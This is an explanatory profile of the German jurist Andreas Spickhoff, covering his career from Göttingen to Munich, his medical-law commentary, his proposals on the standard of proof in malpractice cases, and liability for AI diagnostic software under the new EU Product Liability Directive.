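# Andreas Spickhoff: career and work of a German scholar of civil and medical law

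## How did Andreas Spickhoff train, and which posts has he held?

Andreas Spickhoff is a German scholar of civil and medical law whose work now includes digital and AI-based medicine. He was born in Wuppertal in 1962, according to KrimDok's *Spickhoff, Andreas 1962-*, an entry in a criminology catalogue at the University of Tübingen. Since 2015 he has held a chair (Lehrstuhl), a full professorship with its own field, staff and budget, at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU). His page in the LMU faculty directory, *Prof. Dr. jur. Andreas Spickhoff*, gives its English name as the Chair of Private and Medical Law. He previously held posts in Jena, Regensburg and Göttingen.

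Medical law (Medizinrecht) has no code of its own. It includes civil law, above all liability for harm and the treatment contract between patient and provider, which sections 630a to 630h of the German Civil Code (BGB) have regulated since 2013. It also includes parts of criminal law, the professional rules for doctors, health insurance law and the rules for medicines and medical devices. *Medizin und Haftung* (Ahrens, von Bar and colleagues, 2009), a Festschrift (a volume of essays in a scholar's honour) for the 80th birthday of the Göttingen jurist Erwin Deutsch, covers much of this range. Its contributors wrote about proof in court after treatment errors, drug trials on people confined against their will, and statutory health insurers' duty to pay for devices in clinical trials. They also discussed who owns research data, who may set standards for organ transplants, and what justifies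 the criminal ban on killing at the victim's request.

Medical law has grown quickly. Spickhoff, one of the five editors, remarked in the foreword he signed that Deutsch's textbook on the subject had roughly tripled in length since its first edition and passed a thousand pages. University teachers of medical law held their first conference only in May 2008, in Halle.

Spickhoff edits *Medizinrecht*, a commentary (Kommentar) on medical law. Much of German legal scholarship takes this form, a reference book that explains a statute section by section. A commentary's entry on section 823 of the BGB, for example, gives the wording, explains each term, and covers the court decisions on it and the points on which scholars disagree. Courts cite commentaries, so a commentator's opinion on an open point can end up in the case law. Janda's review of Spickhoff's commentary, *Andreas Spickhoff (Hrsg.),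 Medizinrecht* (2023), appeared in a journal in the field.

### The road to a German chair

A future law professor in Germany normally starts out like a future judge or attorney, with university study, a first state examination, about two years of practical training and a second state examination. The doctorate comes in between or just after. The next step is the habilitation, a further qualification for which the candidate usually writes a second major thesis, by convention on a different subject from the doctoral thesis.

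This path took one law professor 17 years, according to his CV on the website of Goethe University Frankfurt. He began his studies in 1990, passed the first state examination in 1995, completed his doctorate in 1998, passed the second state examination in 2000 and completed his habilitation in 2005. The habilitation gave him a licence to teach named subjects, in his case civil law, intellectual property and German legal history. He then stood in for vacant chairs in Bonn and Frankfurt for two years before getting his own chair in 2007.

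The licence does not guarantee a post. A university must first issue a call (Ruf), and *Rolle rückwärts*, an article about the withdrawal of such a call, describes the usual steps. The faculty forms an appointments committee, which invites some applicants to give trial lectures and sometimes approaches people who have not applied. After narrowing the field, the committee asks scholars elsewhere for written assessments and adopts a list of candidates. Several university bodies vote on the list. The state minister or, in most German states by now, the head of the university then issues the call to a candidate, and the two sides negotiate terms.

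Scholars generally cannot get a chair in the faculty where they habilitated, so a first chair nearly always means a move. Universities also call professors who already hold chairs, which can lead to later moves. One of Spickhoff's colleagues at LMU München lists calls to Bayreuth in 2009 and Saarbrücken in 2011.

### Studies and two theses in Göttingen

Spickhoff studied law at the University of Göttingen and elsewhere, according to the university's short profile of him, *Prof. Dr. jur. Andreas Spickhoff*. The profile does not include the names of the other universities or the dates of his examinations.

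His doctorate, also from Göttingen, was in private international law, the rules that decide which country's law applies to a case with links to several countries. His thesis, *Der ordre public im internationalen Privatrecht* (Spickhoff, 1989), dealt with the clause that allows a court to refuse a foreign rule that would otherwise apply. The National Library's record dates the thesis to 1988/89. Metzner published the 314-page book in 1989 as volume 143 of a series on comparative law.

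Courts need such a clause because they choose which country's law applies before they look at what that law says. A German court dividing the estate of a man with ties to another country first uses a connecting fact, such as his nationality or residence, to decide which country's law governs the inheritance. It then looks at that law and may find a rule that gives daughters half of what sons receive. The ordre public clause allows the court to refuse to apply such a rule. Since a reform in 1986, the clause has been in Article 6 of the Introductory Act to the BGB, which bars a foreign rule where the result of applying it would be manifestly incompatible with fundamental principles of German law, and in particular with fundamental rights. Because the test concerns the result in the particular case, the court can still apply the rule if the man had only sons.

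Almost everything then depends on what counts as a fundamental principle, and on how a judge gets from so broad a phrase to a decision. Lawyers call this step "concretisation", and the subtitle of the thesis, *Entwicklung – Struktur – Konkretisierung*, lists it after the development and structure of the clause. Spickhoff's thesis came soon after a new statutory text, when other scholars in the field were also working on this question. Jayme (1989), *Methoden der Konkretisierung des ordre public im Internationalen Privatrecht*, is the published version of a January 1988 lecture on methods for giving the clause concrete content.

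For his habilitation he turned to tort law, the part of civil law on liability for harm outside contracts. Heymann published his 1996 Göttingen thesis, *Gesetzesverstoß und Haftung* ("breach of statute and liability", 381 pages), in 1998. The National Library files it under the keywords protective statute, tort and liability, which point to section 823(2) of the BGB.

That provision makes sense only in light of how German law treats losses. A person bears their own loss unless there is a special reason to shift it to someone else. Teaching material from Saarland University gives the Latin maxim for this, *casum sentit dominus*, and lists the possible reasons: wrongdoing and fault, the risks of a lawful but dangerous activity, permitted intrusions to avert a danger, and guarantees or insurance. The BGB's law of torts mostly covers wrongdoing and fault, but it has no general rule that whoever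 carelessly causes a loss must pay for it. Section 823(1) protects life, body, health, freedom, property and comparable rights, but does not cover purely financial loss.

Section 823(2) provides a second route to damages. Whoever breaches a statute intended to protect another person owes that person damages, and such a statute can protect money as well. The victim of a swindler, for example, can sue on the basis of the criminal ban on fraud. But few of a modern state's thousands of statutes mention damages, so a court has to work out whether the rule protects individuals or only the general public, whether the claimant is one of those individuals, and whether the loss is of the kind the rule should prevent. A ban on stopping next to a building site is there to keep traffic moving, and it does not obviously protect the profits of a builder whose crane stands idle because somebody parked there.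 Some statutes also forbid conduct regardless of fault, whereas damages under section 823(2) always require fault.

The National Library has put only the tables of contents of the two books online. The titles and keywords show which questions Spickhoff started with but not how he answered them, so they cannot establish that he held a particular theory of protective statutes or used a particular method for the ordre public clause. Medicine appears in neither title and in none of the keywords, but the second book's subject is closely related to medical law. Statutes govern drug trials, the sale of medicines and the right to practise, and a breach raises the question of whether the patient can claim damages.

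Neither library record names Spickhoff's supervisor. Erwin Deutsch is the obvious guess. KrimDok's *Deutsch, Erwin 1929-2016* lists him as professor of civil law, medical law and comparative law in Göttingen from 1963, and former pupils often edit a professor's Festschrift. In his foreword, Spickhoff also writes with some warmth about the meetings that former staff of Deutsch's chair hold every two years, but he does not call Deutsch his supervisor there.

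### From Jena to Munich

Spickhoff's first post after his habilitation was at Friedrich-Schiller-Universität Jena, where KrimDok lists him from 1996 to 2000. The entry does not give his title, so it is unclear whether he held a chair there and, if so, in which subjects.

KrimDok then has nothing until 2009, but other documents put Spickhoff in Regensburg for most of that gap. The earliest is the preface to *Die Struktur des Haftungsrechts* (Jansen, 2003), a habilitation thesis on tort liability submitted to the Regensburg law faculty at the beginning of 2002. Jansen thanks Spickhoff for a detailed and stimulating second report on the thesis and says that he, together with the whole faculty, helped to complete the procedure by 17 April. This wording fits a member of the faculty much better than an outside assessor. Spickhoff had habilitated on the same subject six years before.

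His move into medical law is also visible in Regensburg. He edited, with Deutsch and two others, the proceedings of a conference on clinical trials held there in 2003. Universität Regensburg's *Jahresbericht 2004* reported that the law faculty had set up a research unit for medical law. The unit was part of a wider focus on ethics and human dignity, which the university was building up through targeted appointments. The medical, philosophical and Catholic theological faculties also contributed to this focus. The passage names no professors, but by 2009 the list of editors in the Festschrift gave Spickhoff's address as the university's research unit for medical law and health law.

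Spickhoff may well have gone directly from Jena to Regensburg in 2000, but the evidence for his presence there begins in spring 2002. Neither Jansen's preface nor the Festschrift gives the title of his Regensburg chair.

The end date is more certain, as KrimDok lists him in Göttingen from 2009. The Festschrift, which marked a birthday on 6 April of that year, seems to date from the weeks of the move, because the address is still Regensburg but the foreword mentions a congress that had just ended "here in Göttingen".

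He returned to the University of Göttingen, where he had written his two theses, to hold the Chair of Civil Law, Medical Law, Private International Law and Comparative Law (Lehrstuhl für Bürgerliches Recht, Medizinrecht, Internationales Privatrecht und Rechtsvergleichung). Both KrimDok and the university give this title. The chair combined the subject of his doctorate with the field he had taken up since. Three of its four subjects were also Deutsch's, though that alone does not prove that Spickhoff took over Deutsch's old chair. Göttingen had a long tradition in medical law by then. Spickhoff recalls in his foreword that the Volkswagen Foundation had supported the subject there early on, under Deutsch and the jurist Hans-Ludwig Schreiber.

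In Göttingen, Spickhoff was also dean, the elected head of the law faculty, and managing director of two university centres, one for medical law and one for notarial law. Notarial law is important in Germany because sales of land and many company documents need a notary. The university gives no dates for the three offices, but he presumably held them between 2009 and 2015, when he had his chair there.

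In 2015 he moved to Munich, where his chair is called Lehrstuhl für Bürgerliches Recht und Medizinrecht. LMU translates "Bürgerliches Recht" as "private law" in the English version. The title no longer includes private international law and comparative law, so medical law is the only special field it names beside general civil law. A scholar at the chair has been working towards her habilitation since April 2019 in a fixed-term post as academic councillor (Akademische Rätin auf Zeit), according to her CV at LMU München.

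Spickhoff has also taught outside Germany. His page in the University of Vienna's course directory, *Dr. Andreas Spickhoff*, lists one course, held in the summer semester of 2024, on current questions in the law governing doctors, including liability, advance directives and reproductive medicine. The page lists no professorship or other standing post in Vienna.

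## What has he written and edited on medical law?

Spickhoff's largest project in medical law is the commentary *Medizinrecht*, which C.H. Beck publishes as volume 64 of its Beck'sche Kurz-Kommentare (short commentaries). The third edition ran to more than 3,000 pages. Spickhoff is the sole editor of the first four editions, but library catalogues list the first under Spickhoff, Barth and Schuhr (2011), the second under Barth, Greiner and colleagues (2014) and the third under Spickhoff, Barth and colleagues (2018), because cataloguers picked a few names from a long list of authors.

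The fourth edition of Spickhoff's *Medizinrecht* covers legal issues raised by Covid-19, such as triage and compulsory vaccination, and new EU rules on medicines and medical devices. It probably came out in 2022 or 2023, since Janda reviewed the commentary in 2023. A fifth edition does not seem to have appeared yet.

The commentary covers more than 40 statutes and regulations, some in full and others only where they affect medicine, whereas most German commentaries explain one statute. Schweitzer's *Medizinrecht*, a bookseller's page for the third edition, includes the table of contents. Book V of the Social Code, on statutory health insurance, takes up about 930 pages, the BGB about 250, the Medicines Act about 235 and the Criminal Code about 225. The BGB part includes the treatment contract, tort law, parentage and the guardianship of adults. A short chapter covers private international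 law, the field of Spickhoff's doctorate.

Forty-five people wrote the fourth edition. Many are practising lawyers, and others are professors or former judges of Germany's highest courts. The list of contributors still includes Erwin Deutsch, who died in 2016. Spickhoff is both editor and author, but the list does not match names to chapters, so it does not show which parts he wrote.

The sales page for Spickhoff's fourth edition quotes eight reviews of the third edition. All are favourable, as expected in marketing material, but they differ on who should buy the book. Gerhard Igl, a law professor, thought it suited professionals who need a quick and reliable answer in a particular area of medical law more than people who only occasionally deal with the field. Herbert Matschiner, writing in a health insurer's magazine, thought beginners could also use it and delay buying a separate commentary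 for each area.

### A missed tumour

A lawyer might consult the commentary for a case like this. A patient sees her doctor about a lump. The doctor feels it, thinks it harmless and sends her home without a scan. A year later, another doctor finds a tumour that has spread.

The relevant rules came into the BGB with the Patients' Rights Act of 2013. In his 2024 article *Die Reform der Arzthaftung im europäischen Umfeld* in the journal MedR, Spickhoff describes medical liability as judge-made law before the Act and, in substance, ever since. Deutsch and a colleague had proposed a statutory treatment contract in the early 1980s, but the 2002 reform of the law of obligations left it out. The Social Democrats then took up patients' rights while in opposition. By Spickhoff's account, the governing parties legislated mainly to keep the issue out of an election campaign, and wrote down what the courts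 were already doing. He compares the result to the preface of *Max und Moritz*, whose narrator merely records what the two boys did.

He does not object to the restraint, because German liability was already strict by international standards and he thinks a one-sided tightening would have encouraged defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests and treatments to protect themselves. But he complains that parliament put some doubtful court-made rules into the statute without examining them.

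The patient and her doctor have a treatment contract under section 630a. It obliges the doctor to treat her competently, but not to cure her. The treatment must meet the generally accepted professional standard at the time, so later medical findings do not count against the doctor. Peter Gaidzik, writing in Jahn, Kim and colleagues' conference volume *Medizinrecht* (2015), takes this standard to mean the conduct of a conscientious specialist in the same situation. The section also lets the two sides agree on a different standard. The legislature intended this for new and alternative treatments, but Gaidzik asks whether a patient could also waive part of the ordinary standard, and whether the constitution would allow that when life and health are at stake.

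A patient can be in a much better position in court if the doctor never ordered a scan, which is a failure to gather findings, than if the doctor ordered one and misread it, which is a diagnostic error. Gaidzik regrets that the Act neither draws this distinction clearly nor defines a "gross" treatment error, although much depends on whether an error is gross.

### Consent and information

Before a procedure, the doctor has to explain it, including its risks and alternatives, and the patient has to consent (sections 630d and 630e). If they later disagree about whether this happened, the doctor has to prove that it did. Section 630c may help the patient with the lump more than the rules on consent, since nobody operated on her. It requires the doctor to tell a patient what she must do for her own safety, for example to come back if the lump grows.

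A surgeon needs consent to remove the tumour, but if the patient is 16, the law is unsettled on whose consent is required. Section 630d requires the consent of any patient capable of giving it, which includes some minors. But it also leaves "further requirements" in other provisions untouched, and lawyers disagree on whether parental custody is one of these. If it is, the parents have to agree as well.

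Some civil courts let capable minors decide alone, at least on less serious procedures, while others require the parents' agreement, and one appeal court did so even for a Covid vaccination. Spickhoff thinks capable minors should in principle decide alone, under the present law and under any reform. Most criminal lawyers agree with him, but the prevailing view in civil law is probably against him. His best argument is that, under the prevailing civil law view, a seriously ill teenager whose parents refuse a medically necessary operation has to take them to the family court first.

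Section 630c also contains the Act's most disputed information duty. A doctor who can see signs of a treatment error must tell the patient if the patient asks or her health is in danger. The first doctor may therefore have to admit that a scan was called for. At the Bundestag health committee's hearing on the draft, the expert Anke Plener argued that this duty might be unconstitutional, because nobody has to incriminate themselves (*Wortprotokoll 87. Sitzung des Ausschusses für Gesundheit*, 2012). The draft restricted the use of such an admission in criminal proceedings, but prosecutors could still call the patient as a witness. Plener preferred a duty to report complications as facts, without a legal judgement.

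Spickhoff was also an expert at that hearing. Mechthild Dyckmans, a Free Democrat, opened the questioning by asking him about this duty and whether the draft left the courts enough room to develop the law. He later wrote a 36-page essay on the Act's information duties for Jahn and colleagues' volume, based on a talk he gave in October 2014 to scholarship holders of the Cusanuswerk, a Catholic foundation. The essay covers self-incrimination, patients who waive an explanation, the cost of interpreters, and the duty to warn patients about bills that their insurer may not pay. In his 2024 article, Spickhoff agrees with the Federal Court of Justice that the Act largely adopted the court's principles on information.

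### Proving that the delay did the harm

Even if the court finds that the doctor should have ordered a scan, the patient still has to show that the lost year made a difference. Many claims fail at this point. Jörg Heynemann, a lawyer who specialises in medical cases, estimated from experience, without statistics, that 70 to 80 per cent of claims with a proven simple error fail this way.

The reason is the standard of proof, meaning how sure the judge has to be. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the judge must be fully convinced that the error caused the first injury. Under section 287, a clear balance of probability is enough only for the consequences of that injury.

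But if the error was gross, section 630h(5) presumes that it caused the injury, and the doctor has to prove otherwise. The same applies to a failure to gather findings that was not itself gross, if the missing test would, with sufficient probability, have shown something that called for action, and ignoring that result would have been a gross error. The patient with the lump may well meet both conditions, since a scan would probably have shown the tumour and no competent doctor would have ignored it.

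Spickhoff uses an older case from the Federal Court of Justice to show how far this goes. A hospital treated an accident victim for several fractures but missed one in her pelvis. After four weeks, staff had her walk without crutches, and when she complained of pain they examined her again but took no X-ray. The bone healed out of place and left her in permanent pain. An expert estimated a probability of up to 90 per cent that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. The trial court dismissed her claim, and the appeal court awarded €3,000 for the delay and the needless pain. The Federal Court of Justice reversed the burden of proof for all the lasting damage. The hospital could not rebut the presumption that its error had caused the damage, since even a probability of 90 per cent falls short of full conviction.

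Spickhoff thinks it is hard to justify reversing the burden of proof after a gross error. Courts say that such an error makes it harder to find out what happened, so the doctor should bear the uncertainty. He replies that a more serious error is not necessarily more likely to have caused the harm. As far as he knows, no other country has adopted the rule. Many foreign courts decide on the balance of probability, so they need it less.

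He does not expect German politicians to abolish the reversal. He proposes keeping it and applying the lower standard of section 287 to the whole chain of causation in medical cases, for both sides. The table uses illustrative percentages to show what this would probably mean for a patient.

| Probability that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm | Today, patient has the burden | Today, doctor has the burden | Proposal, patient has the burden | Proposal, doctor has the burden |
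|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | loses | wins | loses | loses |
| 50% | loses | wins | loses | wins |
| 70% | loses | wins | wins | wins |

Under the proposal, patients with strong evidence of causation would no longer depend on whether an expert calls the error gross. But the woman with the pelvic fracture would probably have lost her claim for the lasting damage.

Two of his other examples show the effect of the present split. In one, paramedics in Switzerland suspected that a German visitor had a pelvic fracture, and the hospital did not follow it up. She became incontinent, and experts thought it 60 to 70 per cent likely that prompt treatment would have prevented this. A German court would apply Swiss liability law, which does not reverse the burden of proof, together with the strict German standard of proof. She would lose, although she would have a claim if either country's system were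 applied as a whole.

The other example comes from Hamburg, where a university hospital gave patients with rectal cancer unusually high doses of radiation. Many later developed adhesions, probably but not certainly because of the dose. The effect of the radiation on their cells was treated as the first injury, so the adhesions counted as mere consequences, the lower standard applied, and all the patients received compensation. Spickhoff comes close to calling this a trick. The case is good evidence for his view that the strict standard is less strict in practice than on paper, though a defender of the standard could answer that courts should apply it as written.

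A footnote traces the idea to his habilitation thesis, *Gesetzesverstoß und Haftung*, which already favoured applying section 287 to the whole causal chain. In claims under section 823(2), the subject of that book, liability starts with the breach, as in contract. Only section 823(1) makes bodily injury part of the ground of liability, and Spickhoff thinks lawyers have let this one provision shape all the others.

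### Opponents and alternatives

The dispute is still open. On 25 March 2026 the Bundestag's health committee heard experts on a Green motion to reform the Act (*Wortprotokoll der 37. Sitzung*, 2026). The standard of proof was a central topic, though Spickhoff was not among the experts.

Christian Katzenmeier, a law professor in Cologne, opposed a lower standard of proof. He argued that the ground of liability in a typical medical case is the patient's injury, in contract as much as in tort, so the strict standard covers everything up to that injury. The same applies to a gym that injures a customer. He also doubted that courts can measure probabilities more than roughly, and warned that wider liability could make insurance unaffordable in high-risk specialties. Thomas Gutmann of the University of Münster disagreed. He argued that a patient who sues in contract has to prove the breach to the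 judge's full conviction, but that the lower standard in section 287 should govern what follows from the breach. He accused the Federal Court of Justice of ignoring this since the reform of the law of obligations.

Katzenmeier's point about rough estimates is weaker than it sounds, because section 630h(5) already requires courts to ask what a missing test would probably have shown. The comparison with the gym is harder to answer. Spickhoff concedes that equal treatment may require the lower standard outside medicine too, but he leaves the question undecided.

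He rejects two other ways of helping patients who cannot prove causation. One, favoured by Gerhard Wagner, another scholar of liability law, is compensation in proportion to probability, so that a 40 per cent chance that the doctor caused the harm would bring 40 per cent of the damages. Spickhoff objects that the doctor either caused the harm or did not, and that reliable percentages are often missing. The lack of reliable percentages is also a problem for his own proposal, but a smaller one, because a court would only need to know whether one side's account is clearly more probable.

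The other alternative is a hardship fund, which the coalition agreement of 2021 promised. Spickhoff argues that either such a fund would pay for every medical misfortune, at great expense, or its effort would go into deciding who qualifies. In 2012 Dieter Hart proposed a narrower version to the Bundestag, a capped trial scheme for patients with serious harm, an unreasonable social burden and a probable treatment error. He also said there would be no room for his fund if parliament adopted the lower standard of proof that Spickhoff had brought up in his written statement.

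### Textbook, casebook and other editing

Spickhoff is also a co-author of Deutsch's textbook, which shares the title *Medizinrecht* with the commentary and reached its seventh edition in 2014. The textbook is organised by subject, from the licence to practise to reproductive medicine, whereas the commentary is organised by statute. It distinguishes eight ways in which the law makes proof easier for patients. It also discusses the insurance schemes that Sweden and New Zealand use to compensate people for treatment injuries. Spickhoff wrote in 2024 that proposals to replace liability with insurance had never been convincing.

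Spickhoff and Silvia Deuring edited a casebook for students, *Fälle zum Medizin- und Gesundheitsrecht*. C.F. Müller published it in 2021, according to Deuring's publication list at LMU. Most of the cases come from real court decisions that the Munich faculty had used in class or set as five-hour examinations. They usually involve several areas of law, and the editors also recommend them as revision for the general state examination.

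Spickhoff's *Medizin- und Gesundheitsrecht* is a collection of statutes without commentary, current to April 2024. He and the lawyer Boris Handorn, who also writes for the Beck commentary, edited a handbook on the law of medical research, which Hart reviewed in MedR (2024).

While in Regensburg, he also edited Springer's book series *MedR Schriftenreihe Medizinrecht*. One volume, Wienke and Dierks's *Zwischen Hippokrates und Staatsmedizin*, marked 25 years of the DGMR, the German Society for Medical Law, and examined what had become of the doctor's role at the start of the 21st century.

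## How did his work come to cover digital and AI-based medicine?

Spickhoff came to AI mainly through product liability, the law on manufacturers' responsibility for harm caused by defective products. He reveals most about his views on AI in a 30-page chapter on what the new EU Product Liability Directive means for Germany, published in Ebers, Gsell and colleagues' *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025). He treats AI there as one kind of product among many and does not discuss medical AI separately. But many of his examples are medical, such as an asthma spray that patients overuse and a faulty freezer that destroys stored sperm.

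### From data to remote treatment

The chapter's footnotes show that his work on the subject goes back to 1992, when he published an article on a supplier's duty to give information. He now covers parts of the German Product Liability Act in a large online commentary on the BGB.

In 2011 he wrote about whether tort law should protect data as such. If someone destroys a computer, its owner can claim for the damage to the machine and for the lost files. A person whose files were on a cloud provider's server is worse off, because the server belongs to somebody else. Some scholars would therefore treat data as a right comparable to property under section 823(1). Spickhoff rejected this view in 2011 and again in a 2022 tort law textbook. He accepts that the new directive closes this gap in product liability, though only for data not used for professional purposes.

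Spickhoff's *Rechtsfragen der grenzüberschreitenden Fernbehandlung* (2018), the opening article in MedR's August issue, covers the legal questions of remote treatment across borders. Such treatment is digital medicine, though it does not need AI. The subject combines medical law with private international law. If a doctor in Vienna advises a patient in Munich by video and misses something serious, a court first has to decide whether Austrian or German law governs the claim.

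He dealt with medical AI directly as an academic reviewer when he wrote a position statement on Christian Günther's doctoral thesis. The thesis, submitted to LMU's law faculty in June 2023, covers AI and informed consent in the United Kingdom and California. In *Artificial Intelligence, Patient Autonomy and Informed Consent*, Günther (2024) argues that patients usually have good reason to trust a human expert but cannot simply transfer that trust to a machine that has taken over part of the expert's work. A system may also make choices that depend on the patient's values without involving the patient. In the preface, Günther thanks his three assessors together for generous assessments and critical remarks, so it does not show what Spickhoff thought of the argument.

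On 11 July 2024 he spoke at an LMU conference on the new EU Product Liability Directive. The provisional programme, LMU München's *Die neue EU-Produkthaftungsrichtlinie* (2024), lists him as the speaker on German law and Oliver Brand of the University of Mannheim as the speaker on medical devices, so Spickhoff was evidently there as an expert on liability in general.

The conference volume, *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, came out on 10 July 2025, after the EU had adopted the final directive, and Spickhoff based his chapter on that text. In the conference report, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, Suilmann writes that Spickhoff viewed the directive favourably because it improves consumer protection. Spickhoff's chapter is more reserved. He welcomes much of the directive as necessary modernisation but thinks the rules on evidence did not turn out well.

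### When the software misses the tumour

Suppose a radiologist uses diagnostic software to examine a patient's scan. The software finds nothing suspicious, the radiologist accepts the result, and a tumour goes untreated for a year. Beck (2019), in *KI-gestützte Diagnosesysteme*, described a similar case in a lecture in Zurich. The system did not suggest the correct diagnosis because the data made it seem very unlikely, and the radiologist could not follow the reasons for the suggestions it did make.

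Under the general rules, a radiologist is not automatically at fault for the software's mistake. The patient has to show that a conscientious specialist would not have relied on the result in that situation. Much then depends on what the radiologist did. If the radiologist studied the images and also overlooked the tumour, that is a diagnostic error. If the radiologist trusted the software and left out a further test that the patient's symptoms called for, that may be a failure to gather findings.

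Spickhoff's chapter does not discuss whether doctors or hospitals are liable for relying on AI. Mühlböck and Taupitz had already examined liability for medical AI in a 40-page article in a civil law journal, *Haftung für Schäden durch KI in der Medizin* (2021). He does not cite it, so the chapter does not show whether he agrees with them. His proposal to lower the standard of proof in medical cases would help patients harmed by the use of AI as much as any others, but it is not specific to AI.

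If the patient's contract is with the hospital, the hospital is liable for the radiologist's errors. It can also be liable for its own errors, such as buying unsuitable software, failing to train its staff or ignoring a safety update. These claims require fault. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI, but Clemens Danda, one of the editors of the conference volume, notes that the plan failed. National law therefore still governs these claims.

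A hospital that trains its own diagnostic model, or retrains one it has bought, may be liable as a manufacturer. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The same liability applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Spickhoff thinks products for non-commercial research, for example at universities, are probably exempt because the directive requires a business activity. He adds that a court could interpret "business activity" more broadly, which might affect university hospitals.

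### The claim against the manufacturer

The existing German Act applies to movable things and electricity. Most German scholars also included software, but some did not, and the European Court of Justice held that information in a newspaper is not a product. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's own computers or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Spickhoff thinks a company that sells such software in a package with paid services is probably liable as the manufacturer of the whole package. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

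The directive does not cover mere information. This could lead to disputes over diagnostic AI. Its output is information about a patient, but the patient could argue that the fault is in the software that produced it. According to Suilmann, Susanne Augenhofer of the University of Innsbruck said at the conference that liability should also cover harmful information.

The manufacturer is liable without fault. Spickhoff illustrates this with a restaurant guest who ate a redcurrant cake contaminated with hepatitis A. The cook was infected, and the restaurant's operator could not have known this at the time. The Frankfurt appeal court still held the operator liable as the cake's manufacturer. But Spickhoff thinks such cases are rare, because ordinary German tort law is already strict with manufacturers and has always applied to software.

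The patient must also show that the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. One missed tumour does not prove a defect, since no diagnostic method finds every tumour. Brand said at the conference that the requirement that AI output be repeatable also complicates both the certification of a medical device and the idea of a defect.

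Several of the directive's rules on defects are important for AI:

- **Learning:** The court has to take into account that a product can go on learning after its release. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- **Updates:** If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example because it can still supply updates, the relevant date for judging safety moves forward to when that control ends. Spickhoff would apply the later date only to the safety of the latest update or upgrade, including for AI systems, and judge unchanged hardware by the standard at the time of its release.
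- **Misuse:** Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable mistakes by users, including mistakes under stress or from a lack of concentration. Spickhoff mentions a doctor who injected an anaesthetic into an artery although the instructions warned against this in bold type. He does not apply the rule to doctors who trust software too much, but a patient's lawyer could try to.

Spickhoff finds that, compared with existing German tort law, the directive clarifies some points but hardly tightens liability dramatically. The liability scholar Gerhard Wagner, by contrast, has called it a complete overhaul.

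### Proving a defect in an AI system

His main criticism concerns evidence. The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, but she has no access to the training data or the test results. The directive therefore lets the court order disclosure once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The manufacturer may even have to compile new documents. This goes well beyond the existing German duty to give information, which Spickhoff wrote about in 1992.

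He sees a loose parallel to US pretrial discovery and worries that too much disclosure could lead companies to move development and production elsewhere. One remedy would be a closed procedure in which only the court and experts or lawyers bound to secrecy see the documents. In the commentary *Medizinrecht*, whose fourth edition he dates to 2022, he had already supported such a procedure for disputes over a patient's access to her medical file. But he doubts that every lawyer would keep the documents secret, given what happens with investigation files in criminal cases.

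The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds the evidence, if the software breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A breach of safety rules can also support a claim under section 823(2) of the BGB, the provision underlying Spickhoff's habilitation thesis, and he expects this to remain the case.

The most important presumption for AI applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The patient then only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, which Spickhoff takes to mean more likely than not. The directive's introductory recitals give innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity. They also make clear that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works.

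Spickhoff finds the rule badly written. Read literally, the article seems to require full proof of the causal link, while the recitals show that a likely link is enough. He also finds it unclear what complexity has to do with the probability of a defect. He compares this with the reversal of the burden of proof after a gross treatment error. Wagner justifies that reversal mainly by the probability that such an error caused the harm, but Spickhoff sides with Christian Katzenmeier, who does not.

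Spickhoff compares another passage to the hopping procession in Echternach, Luxembourg, proverbially two steps forward and one back. Under it, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market, but not if the defect lies in software, or in the lack of a necessary safety update, and the manufacturer had control over it.

Apart from these special rules, the directive leaves the standard of proof to national law. German law requires full conviction, which Spickhoff puts at more than 90 per cent. The chapter makes clear that this standard comes from section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, although Suilmann attributes it to section 287. A claimant could therefore win in one member state and lose in another on the same evidence, even though the directive is supposed to harmonise liability. Spickhoff thinks the obvious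 solution would have been to lower the standard throughout the EU, much as he proposes for German medical cases.

The strict standard can also hurt manufacturers. If the patient proves that the software was defective and her harm is typical of such a defect, as the advance of an overlooked tumour probably is, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer then has to disprove the link. If German courts demand full conviction for that too, the manufacturer could lose as the hospital did in the fractured pelvis case, which Spickhoff cites here. Boris Handorn, his co-editor on the research handbook, argues that courts should not demand too much of manufacturers. Spickhoff doubts that this fits the traditional German approach.

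The radiologist would be in a much better position after a simple diagnostic error, because the patient would have to prove causation to the same high standard. The patient could then win against the manufacturer but lose against the radiologist on the same medical evidence. This comparison follows from the rules as Spickhoff describes them, though he does not make it himself.

### The German implementing law

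Germany has until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. At the 2024 conference, Lars Entelmann of the Federal Ministry of Justice expected a comprehensive revision of the Product Liability Act. Suilmann reports that Entelmann named damage to data, protecting trade secrets during disclosure, and the new presumptions as the hardest points.

The federal government (Bundesregierung) sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, on 19 December 2025. It estimates that the disclosure rules could cost the state courts about €35,000 a year and companies about €26,000. These small sums suggest that the government expects few disputes over disclosure, whereas Spickhoff predicts many.

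The bill then went to the Bundestag. It would completely replace the 1989 Act and cover software, expressly including AI systems, regardless of how the manufacturer supplies it. Van Hövell (2026) still referred to the government's draft in a talk on 23 June 2026 (*Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation*), but parliament may have passed the bill since. If Germany misses the deadline, its courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a patient could not sue a private manufacturer under the directive alone.

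Even if the law were passed on time, it would not help every patient straight away. Ebert (2025) points out in *EU Product Liability Directive* that the new rules apply to products that come onto the EU market after 9 December 2026. If software released in 2025 misses a tumour in 2027, the patient may still have to rely on the old Act and on general tort law.
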